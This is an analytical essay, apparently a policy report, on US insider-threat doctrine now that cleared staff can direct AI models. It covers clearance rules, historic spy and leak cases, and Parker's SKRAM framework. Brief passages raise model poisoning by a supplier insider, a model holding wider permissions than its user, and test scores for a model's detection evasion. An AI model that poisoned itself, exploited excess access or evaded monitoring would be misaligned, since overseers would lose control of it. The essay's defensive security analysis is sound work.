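# Insider threat doctrine when any cleared user can direct a capable AI model

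## How clearances and insider threat programmes work, and where AI models are now in use

Insider threat is the risk that an insider, meaning a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or facilities, uses that access, knowingly or not, to do harm. Governments guard against it by vetting people before granting them access, limiting what each person may see, and watching for misuse afterwards. The American system is the best documented. Since December 2025 the US Defense Department has been giving its staff general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and search through documents. Most of that use involves unclassified material, but some involves classified material.

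### Clearances, eligibility and need-to-know

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts classified information into three levels according to the damage a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some of the most sensitive material is held in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Agencies must also protect controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records or contractors' technical data.

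A security clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information up to a given level, based on the government's judgement that it can trust them. To read a particular document, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires it. An analyst of North Korean shipping with a Top Secret clearance has no right to see the design of an American submarine, even if the design is classified at that level. A cleared user is someone who has a clearance and an account on a protected network.

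The official definition of an insider covers more than cleared users. The governing texts, collected in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), define an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", including buildings, networks and equipment. Insider threat is the danger that such a person "will use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to American security. The definition therefore covers an employee whom a foreign service has tricked as well as one it has bribed. Harm can include espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, and the loss or degradation of a department's resources or capabilities, so someone who wrecks a database without leaking any of it is also an insider threat.

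That breadth drew early criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* objected that the policy put people who do very different things in a single category, which allowed the government to use its spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists against leakers. The order behind the policy forbids programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. This protects an employee who takes a complaint to an inspector general, but does little for one who takes classified documents to a newspaper.

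### The chain of protection

Five measures stand between a would-be harmful insider and serious damage. In the order in which a person meets them, they are:

1. Adjudication is the official decision, against written criteria, on whether a person may hold a clearance, and its purpose is to keep people with worrying loyalties, debts or conduct from getting access at all.
2. Continuous vetting runs automated record checks on cleared people between formal reviews, so that someone who was a good risk when hired does not stay trusted for years after becoming a bad one.
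3. Access control applies need-to-know, together with least privilege (giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires), to stop a trusted person from reaching more than the job calls for.
4. User activity monitoring records and reviews what identified people do on a network, to stop the misuse of legitimate access from going unnoticed.
5. Response covers inquiries, the withdrawal of access and referral to investigators such as the FBI, and it exists to stop a suspected insider from doing further harm and to establish what happened.

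These measures are designed to work together, with each catching some of what the others miss. Adjudicators cannot foresee a divorce or gambling habit ten years off, and access controls do not stop employees from leaking files they need for their jobs.

### From WikiLeaks to the 2012 minimum standards

Clearances are older than government-wide insider threat programmes, which date from 2011. In 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied from a classified network. According to a White House fact sheet, a committee formed after the disclosures proposed a new structure for overseeing how agencies share and protect classified information. President Obama put that structure into effect with Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011.

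After WikiLeaks, the government chose to leave access fairly wide and monitor people more closely rather than share less, and the system has relied on monitoring ever since. The order's opening section keeps the goal of sharing classified information immediately with authorised users around the world, and also demands "sophisticated and vigilant means" of doing so securely.

The order required every agency that operates or uses classified networks to name a senior official, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance each year. It also created an interagency Insider Threat Task Force, co-chaired by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The standards came out in November 2012 along with a National Insider Threat Policy.

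The central idea of the standards is to bring scattered information together. A large print job means little, and so does an unreported trip abroad, but the two in the same month from the same person may mean something. Each agency must therefore give its insider threat staff access to records that used to sit in separate offices:

- from security and counterintelligence, polygraph reports, travel records, foreign contact reports and financial disclosures;
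- from computer security staff, levels of network access, audit data, print logs and unauthorised use of removable media;
- from human resources, payroll and disciplinary files.

Agencies must also be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. Cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, see a banner about it when they use the network, and take awareness training within 30 days of starting and every year after.

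The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) stresses that these duties cover classified information in all its forms, including paper and conversation as well as computer files. Agencies have complied more slowly than the deadlines implied. When the task force developed a more demanding "maturity framework" in 2017 and 2018, many were still working towards the 2012 minimum.

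The standards require agencies to have a monitoring capability on classified networks. On unclassified networks, they require only the signed agreement and the banner, though an agency may do more. This matters for AI because the US government's largest deployment of AI models is on unclassified networks.

### GenAI.mil

That deployment is GenAI.mil, a website through which Defense Department staff can use commercial AI models. The department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched it on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). It certified the platform for controlled unclassified information and opened it to military personnel, civilians and contractors. From the start, the platform offered retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model to use in its answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)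 reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that staff learned of the launch from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI".

GenAI.mil grew quickly at first, with more than one million unique users after two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. (OpenAI's announcement of the same partnership, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), described a platform "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is the size of the workforce, not the number of people who had logged in.) Growth then slowed, with an official putting the total at 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and the technology chief Emil Michael putting it at 1.5 million in June, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By the end of August it was 1.7 million.

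Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported on 24 September that the platform had passed two million users in a single week, citing a senior official. Earlier figures counted everyone who had ever used the platform, so more people used it in that week than had ever used it as of less than a month before. The arrival of new models may explain the jump. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August. Roughly two thirds of a workforce of three million now uses the platform in a busy week.

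They mostly use it for routine work. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, who described document-heavy work in human resources, logistics and contracting. Not every user is cleared, since the platform holds nothing classified, but all of them are insiders under the official definition.

The platform also lets staff build agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The War Department (2026) counted "hundreds of thousands" of them in the first six months, a number that is hard to interpret. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil who complained in September, "I can't build agents." The official also could not connect the platform to an email inbox or reach the models through an API, the interface that lets other software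 call on them. The same article includes a photograph of sailors at Pearl Harbor taking a class on building agents.

The accounts probably differ because people are using "agent" to mean two different things. A saved set of instructions that helps fill in a travel form may count as an agent in the official tally. The frustrated official wanted a program that could act across mail, files and other systems. That second kind would be far more useful to a disloyal employee, and the department has published no separate count of it.

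### What runs on classified networks

The department grades its cloud systems by "impact level". GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. Impact Level 6 covers Secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced commercial model used for classified work. It was made available through Palantir, the data analysis company behind the Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, now use Maven to analyse intelligence and operational data, and it is spreading into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything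 app* (2026). This expansion brings a classified AI system to staff outside intelligence and operations.

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the department disagreed over contract terms. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within days it was looking for replacements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported in late February that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the classified network. By early March xAI had also joined and the Pentagon was still trying to bring in Google, according to Fortune (2026), while the military continued to use Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran.

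On 1 May the department said it had agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so the list does not amount to eight competing chatbots. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some companies were on contract and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether every firm had full authorisation, and the department gave no date for when any model would be available. The wait could be long, since even for unclassified work ChatGPT took nearly seven months to reach GenAI.mil, from OpenAI's announcement on 9 February to its launch on 31 August.

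By September there was firmer evidence of working systems. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that the Maven portion had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Users must have tried the models to compare them, so this is decent evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were both running inside Maven, although it comes from an official with every reason to present the switch as a success.

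The Army's CamoGPT is another working system, though the sourcing is thinner. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by the special operations veterans' association SOAA, says it can process classified information on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. Breaking Defense also mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the ban. Mythos was a then-unreleased Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

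A classified counterpart to GenAI.mil, open to everyone with an account, was still a plan when officials last described it in detail. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, who said in May that the department wanted to extend the platform to Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "anybody with a [Common Access Card]", the department's standard identity card. On the public evidence, then, a cleared user in late 2026 is most likely to encounter an advanced model as a feature of Maven. The department has said it wants a general assistant on every classified desktop, and it has signed many of the contracts it would need.

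### Motive, access and skill

That spring, Michael suggested publicly that a rogue developer at a supplier could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored its instructions. This would be an insider threat, since contractors count as insiders. But the models have a great many users, far more than the few developers at a supplier who have the access to do this.

The records that insider threat programmes gather on those users under the 2012 standards bear on why a person might do harm and what the person can reach. Debts, foreign contacts and disciplinary trouble bear on motive, while network privileges and print logs show what access a person has and how they use it. The programmes do not track skill. A personnel file may mention a degree in computer science, but the standards do not require anyone to weigh it.

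For a long time this was a reasonable omission. A disgruntled clerk with a Secret clearance could take whatever documents they handled, but would usually not have known how to search a million records for the few that a foreign intelligence service would pay for, or how to write a program that corrupted a database without being noticed. Security programmes benefited from this lack of skill without having to plan for it.

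A capable model on the same network loosens that limit. The official who could not build agents on GenAI.mil estimated that four hours of work on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. That is one person's estimate, about honest work, and it also means that government systems still lagged well behind what anyone could buy. The department is trying hard to close the gap. If it succeeds, every account holder will have access to the same twelvefold saving in time, and the software cannot directly detect which of them bear a grudge.

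When AI models end the scarcity of skill, the effect on a doctrine centred on motive and access depends on how much protection that scarcity ever gave. A model changes less than it seems to if the worst insiders of the past were mostly experts, or needed no expertise because the files were open to them. It changes a great deal if many of them were limited by what they knew how to do.

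## What limited the damage in past espionage and leak cases

Past cases give some idea of how much protection the scarcity of skill provided. Even the most damaging insiders did less damage than they might have, because they were limited by motive, authorised access, skill, knowledge of where the valuable material was, time, or fear of detection. A model can help with skill, searching and time, but it leaves a person's motive and clearance largely unchanged. It therefore matters a good deal which of these limits held past insiders back.

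None of the insiders in this section used AI, unlike the Akhter brother who consulted an AI tool while deleting government databases in 2025.

### Who has spied, and why

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) is the fullest public count of Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, used published sources to compare 209 of them, about three a year, and divided them into three groups by when they began.

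| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Served in uniform | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Held a Top Secret clearance | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Held no clearance | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Passed information to someone | 91% | 61% | 72% |
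| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Since 1990 it has nearly matched money as a main motive, with disgruntlement third at 15%. (The study's summary gives 28% for money in the same period, but that is a share of all the motives recorded, and one person could have several.)

The growth in people without clearances partly reflects who was counted, because the later group includes more export-control offenders and unregistered foreign agents. Across all three periods, 62 people had no clearance when they began. A third of them relied on an accomplice who had access, a quarter passed unclassified information, and ten drew on their memory of secrets they had once handled. Herbig's eight categories for how these 62 people got their material do not include breaking into a computer.

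The best sign in Herbig's figures that ignorance protected secrets comes from the 1980s, when nearly two in five spies passed nothing before the authorities intercepted them. Four in five of the decade's uniformed spies came from the six lowest enlisted grades, and many were young volunteers who wanted money and usually failed to get it. The most common way to volunteer was to contact a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the likely ones. These volunteers had a motive and often had access, but they had no idea how to approach a buyer safely. Their ignorance protected secrets after the theft, when the volunteers tried to sell them.

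The figures are otherwise of little use for judging skill, because Herbig coded each person's occupation, clearance and motive, but not what the person knew how to do. Insider threat files also leave this out.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) provides a newer dataset, which runs to 2019 and deals with the risk from immigrants. For later years there are only individual cases, which seem to resemble earlier ones. Jareh Dalke worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) for less than four weeks in 2022 and still tried to pass secrets to Russia, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*. *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) reported in November that Sergeant Jian Zhao faces up to ten years in prison for conspiring to transfer national defence information.

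### Memory, notebooks and socks

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on the country. A fellow student, Marta Rita Velazquez, recruited her in the mid-1980s. According to Herbig, the two women travelled to Cuba in 1985 on false passports, where they trained in encrypted radio messages and operational security and took practice polygraphs to prepare for real ones.

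Montes took no documents home. She memorised what she read at work and typed it up on a laptop in her apartment, so searching her bag or checking her print records would have revealed nothing. Because she feared detection, she took only what she could remember. This limited the volume of what she took much more than the harm she could do, because the most valuable secrets can be very short. She had access to the identities of American covert agents, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), and a name is easy to remember. She also didn't need help working out what the Cuban government would want, since her job was to work on Cuba.

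Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, also spied for Cuba in much the same way. He memorised material or took notes, and only sometimes took a document home overnight. His wife, who never had a clearance, transcribed what he brought home. The couple went three decades without being caught.

Nathan Laatsch's case shows the drawbacks of copying classified material by hand in a hurry. Laatsch, an IT specialist with a degree in cyber security, worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified documents, writing that he did not share the values of the Trump administration. The government passed the email to the United States, and an FBI agent took over the correspondence. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*,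 Laatsch then transcribed material onto a notepad at his desk, smuggled out the notes and left a thumb drive of typed-up documents in a park in northern Virginia. Cameras at the agency filmed him stuffing folded notes into his socks, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge will sentence him in January.

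ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, published the note he left with that first delivery. He wrote that many of the documents had taken him 40 to 60 minutes to copy by hand, and that he had passed over any that were much longer than usual. At that pace, the nine documents on the drive would have taken six to nine hours to copy, and a thousand would have taken four to six months of full-time work.

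Laatsch had access to several repositories of classified material and knew far more about computers than most spies. Lack of time limited him because he had chosen a slow method that kept the files off any removable device. He also complained mildly that nobody had told him which topics were of interest, so he had guessed which documents to pick.

### Hanssen had nearly everything

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the bureau never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form, and it reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. For his last six years he held an unsupervised liaison post at the State Department that took up a few hours a day. He spent much of the remaining workday watching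 films on his laptop and visiting friends.

The FBI gave Robert Hanssen a desktop computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held the bureau's case files, including thousands of documents he had no need to know about. Kenneth Senser, the FBI's security chief, told the Senate that Hanssen had given away about 6,000 pages on 26 diskettes, much of it from this system, and that he "did not need to 'hack'" because his legitimate permissions were enough (Senser (2002)). An outside commission under William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, likewise saw no sign that he had administrator access, according to Route Fifty's *The trick to security* (2002). Dawn reported that Hanssen himself said "any clerk in the bureau could come up with stuff on that system".

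He had more technical ability than his spying usually required. In the early 1990s he broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors and read sensitive Soviet counterintelligence files. He then lost his nerve and reported the break-in to management, claiming he had done it to demonstrate a security flaw. Years later, FBI technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, and he told them he had been trying to connect a colour printer. The FBI accepted both explanations.

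Robert Hanssen told investigators that he "didn't want to be a devastating spy" and had wanted to make a little money and get out, according to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). That is hard to take at face value, since he exposed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them. But his conduct supports the weaker claim that he did not spy as much as he could have. He stopped for years at a time, and before some deliveries he took whatever was at hand. Fear of being identified also held him back. In 1985 he warned the KGB that the documents in one package pointed to him when taken together, even if no single one did.

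Hanssen also frequently searched the case system for his own name and address to find out whether the FBI suspected him, and his mastery of the system helped him follow the team hunting for the spy (Route Fifty, *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks*, 2007). The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only when it already had an allegation against someone, so this rather crude method went unnoticed. The Webster commission thought that an audit programme would surely have flagged him. Evidence from a Russian source finally exposed him (Graves, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, 2026).

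### The bulk leaks

Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old analyst serving in Iraq when she copied the WikiLeaks files. She downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables with Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically, so she could take them all instead of choosing among them. She carried material out on rewritable discs labelled as music. Setting up such a download takes some skill, which someone comfortable with computers could perhaps learn in an afternoon.

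The main limit on what Manning could leak was the network she used. It carried material only up to Secret, so she could not have copied Top Secret cables from it, however patient or skilled she was. Her superiors did not notice the downloads, but she confided in a stranger online, who told the authorities.

As a contractor administering NSA systems in Hawaii, Edward Snowden could move through parts of the network closed to ordinary users, and he used automated tools to collect files. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, many more than journalists have described receiving. But his access still had limits, and he got past one of them by changing employers. He told the *South China Morning Post* in 2013 that he had taken his last job, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked.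 The NSA later tightened its controls on administrators.

The case of Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, comes closest to one in which the theft depended on technical skill. After he fell out with a colleague in 2016, managers took away his administrator privileges on the system where the agency built its hacking tools. At his trial, prosecutors showed that he had kept a way in. He restored the system to a saved earlier state, in which he still had the privileges, copied its backup files, and then undid the restoration and deleted logs. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, and a jury convicted him of the theft in 2022.

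The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reported on the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. The report suggests that Schulte's theft took less skill than it had seemed to. Users shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable media, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The system also lacked user activity monitoring at the time of the theft, more than three years after the national minimum standards had required it on classified networks. The task force could estimate only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a wide range that mostly reflects how little the agency had recorded. But it judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained the folder of finished tools and source code, which was on the same system but better protected.

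Jack Teixeira needed much less skill. He was a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks, a job that gave him access to Top Secret intelligence. From 2022 he shared classified material with friends on the chat platform Discord, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed pages. In September 2022 his supervisors saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. In October they told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and in January 2023 one of them saw him viewing it again. He kept his access throughout. The Air Force's inspector general later found that members of his unit had known of several such incidents and had not fully reported them, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people.

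Teixeira's motive probably limited the harm more than anything else. He wanted to impress and inform a small group of friends, and there is no sign that he tried to find a buyer, although his access would have let him greatly help a foreign intelligence service.

### The cases by limiting factor

The table sorts these people by the limit that seems to have contained the damage most. This takes some judgement, because several limits usually applied at once and insiders describe their own motives favourably.

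| Limit | Cases | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hanssen, Teixeira | Hanssen stopped for years at a time; Teixeira wanted an audience of friends |
| Authorised access | Manning, Snowden, Schulte | Manning's network stopped at Secret; Snowden changed jobs to reach more; better protection kept the finished tools from Schulte |
| Fear of detection | Montes, Myers | Both relied mainly on memory or notes |
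| Time | Laatsch | Copying by hand took up to an hour per document |
| Knowledge of where to look | None chiefly; Laatsch in part | He guessed what the buyer would want |
| Skill | The young volunteers of the 1980s | They did not know how to approach a buyer safely |

None of the people in the skill row is famous, which suggests that the insiders who did the most harm either had enough skill for what they attempted or attempted things that needed very little.

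### Would a model have made any difference?

A junior analyst with a free download tool and an airman with access to a printer produced two of the best-known leaks in American history. Their cases suggest a serious objection to the worry about AI. If lack of skill was never much of a barrier, giving every cleared user a capable model would add little to the danger, and the money would be better spent on removable-media controls and on supervisors who report what they see.

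An AI model would have added little to most of these thefts. Manning and Teixeira copied what the system already showed them, and Hanssen filled his diskettes largely from files he had permission to open. Shared passwords helped even Schulte. A model would have saved these people a few hours. Montes and Laatsch are partial exceptions, because memory and handwriting limited how much they could carry. A model that reduced a forty-page report to its ten most valuable facts would have let them take out more useful information without carrying more. But it would not have made more room to hide notes in a sock, and copying by hand would still have been slow.

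Manning took all of the cables rather than searching through them, and left the sorting to WikiLeaks and the newspapers it worked with. An insider who takes everything doesn't need to know what is valuable, but the download is very large, and a working monitoring system should detect it. Taking only the right twenty documents is much harder to detect, and the people who managed something like it were experts. Montes knew Cuba, and Hanssen knew both Soviet counterintelligence and the FBI's case system. Laatsch had plenty of technical skill but no particular subject expertise, so he had to guess which documents would be valuable.

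Buyers have paid for this kind of expertise. Between 1997 and 2008, James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote some 30 papers on Asian military affairs, typically for $800 to $1,500 each, for a client who passed them to a Chinese government contact. He was back in government as deputy director of Pacific Command's Washington office, with a Top Secret clearance, by the time prosecutors called the papers "thinly disguised regurgitations of classified military reports". Fondren was valuable because he knew which reports mattered and could put them into a form the client could use, which most clerks could not have done. Finding and summarising documents is also one of the main tasks the Defense Department is buying AI models to do.

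The objection is weakest on sabotage, because the familiar cases include almost none of it. Herbig's five types of offence are classic espionage, leaks, acting as a foreign agent, export violations and economic espionage, and none of them covers wrecking a system. In the one case of hers that comes close, Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, kept training materials and technical data on the network that controls military satellites. The data could have allowed someone to disrupt or destroy the system. Orr sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese representative. A buyer would have needed considerable expertise to use it in an attack.

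Outside the classified world, Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who used his legitimate administrator access to lock the city out of parts of its own network. Childs is fairly typical. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. The great majority held technical jobs and had received administrator or similar privileges when hired. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they struck, so many depended on their knowledge of the system.

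Theft by clerks and junior staff is common in the record and sabotage by them is rare, as one would expect if lack of skill had been a barrier to sabotage. But technicians have more access as well as more skill, and they may also have more reason to resent how an organisation runs its computers. The cases cannot separate these explanations, so they do not establish that ordinary employees refrained from sabotage because they lacked the skill.

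Concealment falls somewhere between theft and sabotage. It helps to know what an employer monitors. Laatsch told the supposed foreign official that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him, because they would have to change his permissions and "I'd notice". He also said he could avoid the "stupid mistakes" that other people under investigation made. Schulte deleted logs. Teixeira, by contrast, searched classified reporting for the word "leak" in April 2023, as news of his own leak was breaking, and the search became evidence against him. Hanssen also ran searches for his own name, which a routine audit would have caught.

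Someone with good advice would have made fewer of these mistakes, but skill at hiding from an employer offers little protection against being reported by the people who receive the secrets. The government that Laatsch emailed to offer his help exposed him, as Brazil exposed Jonathan Toebbe, who had offered it US Navy nuclear secrets in 2020.

### The people missing from the record

All of these cases involve people who were caught or whose leaks became public, so the record is a poor guide to how well insiders can avoid detection. American authorities knew nothing of Hanssen's first period of spying until he told them about it after his arrest, and he claimed that the FBI would have had great difficulty finding him if he had been "a more malevolent spy". The CIA learned of the Vault 7 theft about a year after it happened, because WikiLeaks published the files. The CIA's task force admitted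 that the agency might never have known about the theft if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

Herbig called the fall in long spying careers, from 37% of the earliest group to 18% of the latest, a "heartening finding". Part of the improvement may be real, but the most recent group will always seem to have shorter careers because spies who haven't been caught are missing from the data. Someone who began spying in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 would not be counted, whereas investigators have had decades to find the long-serving spies of the 1960s.

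Another missing group bears more directly on the objection. Some employees with a grievance must have considered doing harm and given up because they could not see how to do it, and they appear in no database of spies. If lack of skill stopped many of them, the remaining cases would be mainly thefts that needed little skill, with a few acts by specialists. The record roughly fits that pattern, but it would look the same if lack of skill had stopped hardly anyone and most would-be spies already had easy access to the files. Past cases therefore cannot settle how many people gave up for lack of skill, and a capable model would make the most difference to those people.

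## What a model adds to an insider's abilities

Whether a model would help someone who had given up on harming an employer depends on what that person lacked. Donn Parker, a security researcher who studied computer criminals, divided what an attacker needs into skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motive. Security staff often call this list SKRAM.

### Parker's five elements

*Re-Thinking Online Offenders' SKRAM* (Maimon, Hinton and colleagues, 2017) defines the five terms. Skills are a person's competence at a particular kind of attack. Knowledge is familiarity with methods of attack and with the systems the target uses. Resources include time, money, hardware and software. Authority means access to buildings or information systems, so a cleaner with a master key has a lot of it. Motive is the reason for acting, such as money, revenge, ideology or the thrill.

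A capable model supplies skills by writing a program for someone who has never written one, and knowledge by explaining an unfamiliar database or a page of military abbreviations. The main resource it saves is time. But a general-purpose model was trained mostly on published material, which contains little about how a particular agency lays out its network or who reads its logs. An embedded model, one installed inside an organisation's own network and connected to its documents or tools, can look some of this up in internal manuals.

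A cleared user with a grievance but no technical training already has access, authority and motive, and a model can provide roughly the expertise they lack. A model cannot grant a clearance, admit anyone to a compartment, or give its user a motive such as a grudge or a gambling debt. *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, similarly concludes that AI tools reduce the expertise attackers need, but that attackers still need access to the target and the judgement to check what the tools produce.

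The distinction between skill and authority has exceptions. A skilled hacker can use a flaw in a system to gain permissions that nobody granted, as Robert Hanssen did when he broke into his colleagues' hard drives. An embedded model may also have wider permissions than the person using it, which is a problem for access control. Either way, a user could access more than their clearance and job allow, with no change to their official permissions.

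Parker's data suggest that insiders often lacked the skills to commit computer crime alone. His manual for investigators and prosecutors, the National Institute of Justice's *Computer Crime* (1989), reports collusion in half of 669 known cases of computer abuse. He explained that computer crime "requires more knowledge and access than one individual usually possesses". Often a technologist did the technical part and someone outside the computer department turned it into money. He told investigators that data entry clerks would mostly keep to the work they knew and were unlikely to tamper with programs unless they had a partner.

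A model could take the technologist's place. That removes an obstacle and also a safeguard, since a human partner may refuse, demand a share or go to the police. Not all of Parker's technologists could have done so. One programmer earned an extra $50 a week calculating football odds for his brother-in-law, without knowing that the reports went to an organised crime ring. A series of ordinary-looking requests to a model likewise gives little indication of what the work is for.

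The manual also contains contrary evidence. Parker concluded from interviews with about 100 perpetrators that suspects could be among an organisation's most skilled technologists, often people overqualified for routine jobs. Those people would have needed a model less than most. He warned that the sample was too small to be conclusive. Like the espionage record, it also left out people who gave up.

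### From finding to concealment

An insider who means to do harm usually has to find what matters, understand it, act on it and avoid being noticed. A model saves a different amount of work at each stage.

A model could help a selective thief most in finding the right documents. A conventional search returns documents containing the words someone types, so it works best for people who already know the subject's vocabulary. A model can pick out relevant documents from a plain description of a topic, even when they use other terms. Laatsch had to guess what a foreign government would want and might have guessed better with a model, but Manning and Teixeira would have gained little.

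An insider may also struggle to understand the material. Intelligence and engineering reports are written for readers who know the background, and a clerk may not be able to tell a routine update from a serious secret. A model can explain the terms, compare a report with earlier ones and summarize it in a few sentences, much as Fondren did for his client. It can also omit the important fact or invent one, and a user without subject knowledge may not notice. Such errors matter less if the secrets go to a foreign intelligence service, which has its own experts to check them.

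A model helps an insider more in carrying out sabotage than in carrying out theft. Copying a file that the system already displays takes almost no help, but altering or destroying a system takes commands that an ordinary employee does not know and a model can write. With a chatbot, the user has to carry out the steps, read the error messages and ask again, whereas an agent can do most of this itself. The user still can't check work they don't understand. This is a serious drawback for a spy, because a mistake may raise an alarm, but it matters less to someone who just wants to wreck a database.

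A model probably helps an insider least with concealment. It can explain in general terms what records computers keep, but the insider needs to know which of those records this employer reviews, and how soon. If the model is on the employer's network, the employer may also log the question.

Tests of the models themselves offer some support for this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model showed a sharp rise in hacking ability over earlier models. Its score for evasion, or avoiding detection, was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This is evidence that concealment has improved more slowly than attack, but 52% is not negligible, and the results leave open how good the model's advice on concealment already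 is.

### The expected number of damaging insiders

*Can S.K.R.A.M. Support Quantified Risk Analysis of Computer Related Crime?* asks whether investigators could put numbers on Parker's scheme. A crude version needs only three:

**expected number of damaging insiders = users × share with a harmful motive × share of those able to do serious damage**

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 users, and one in 100,000 of them has a motive to do serious harm. That makes ten people. If 10% of them are able to do it, the expected number of damaging insiders is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.10 = 1. Now suppose that everyone gets a capable model and the able share rises to 60%. The expected number rises to 6, although nobody has become any less loyal. (These numbers are invented, and so are the others in this example.)

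An expected number is an average, so the first network might have no damaging insiders or might have three. If people act independently, the chance of at least one damaging insider is about 63% when the expected number is 1 and more than 99% when it is 6.

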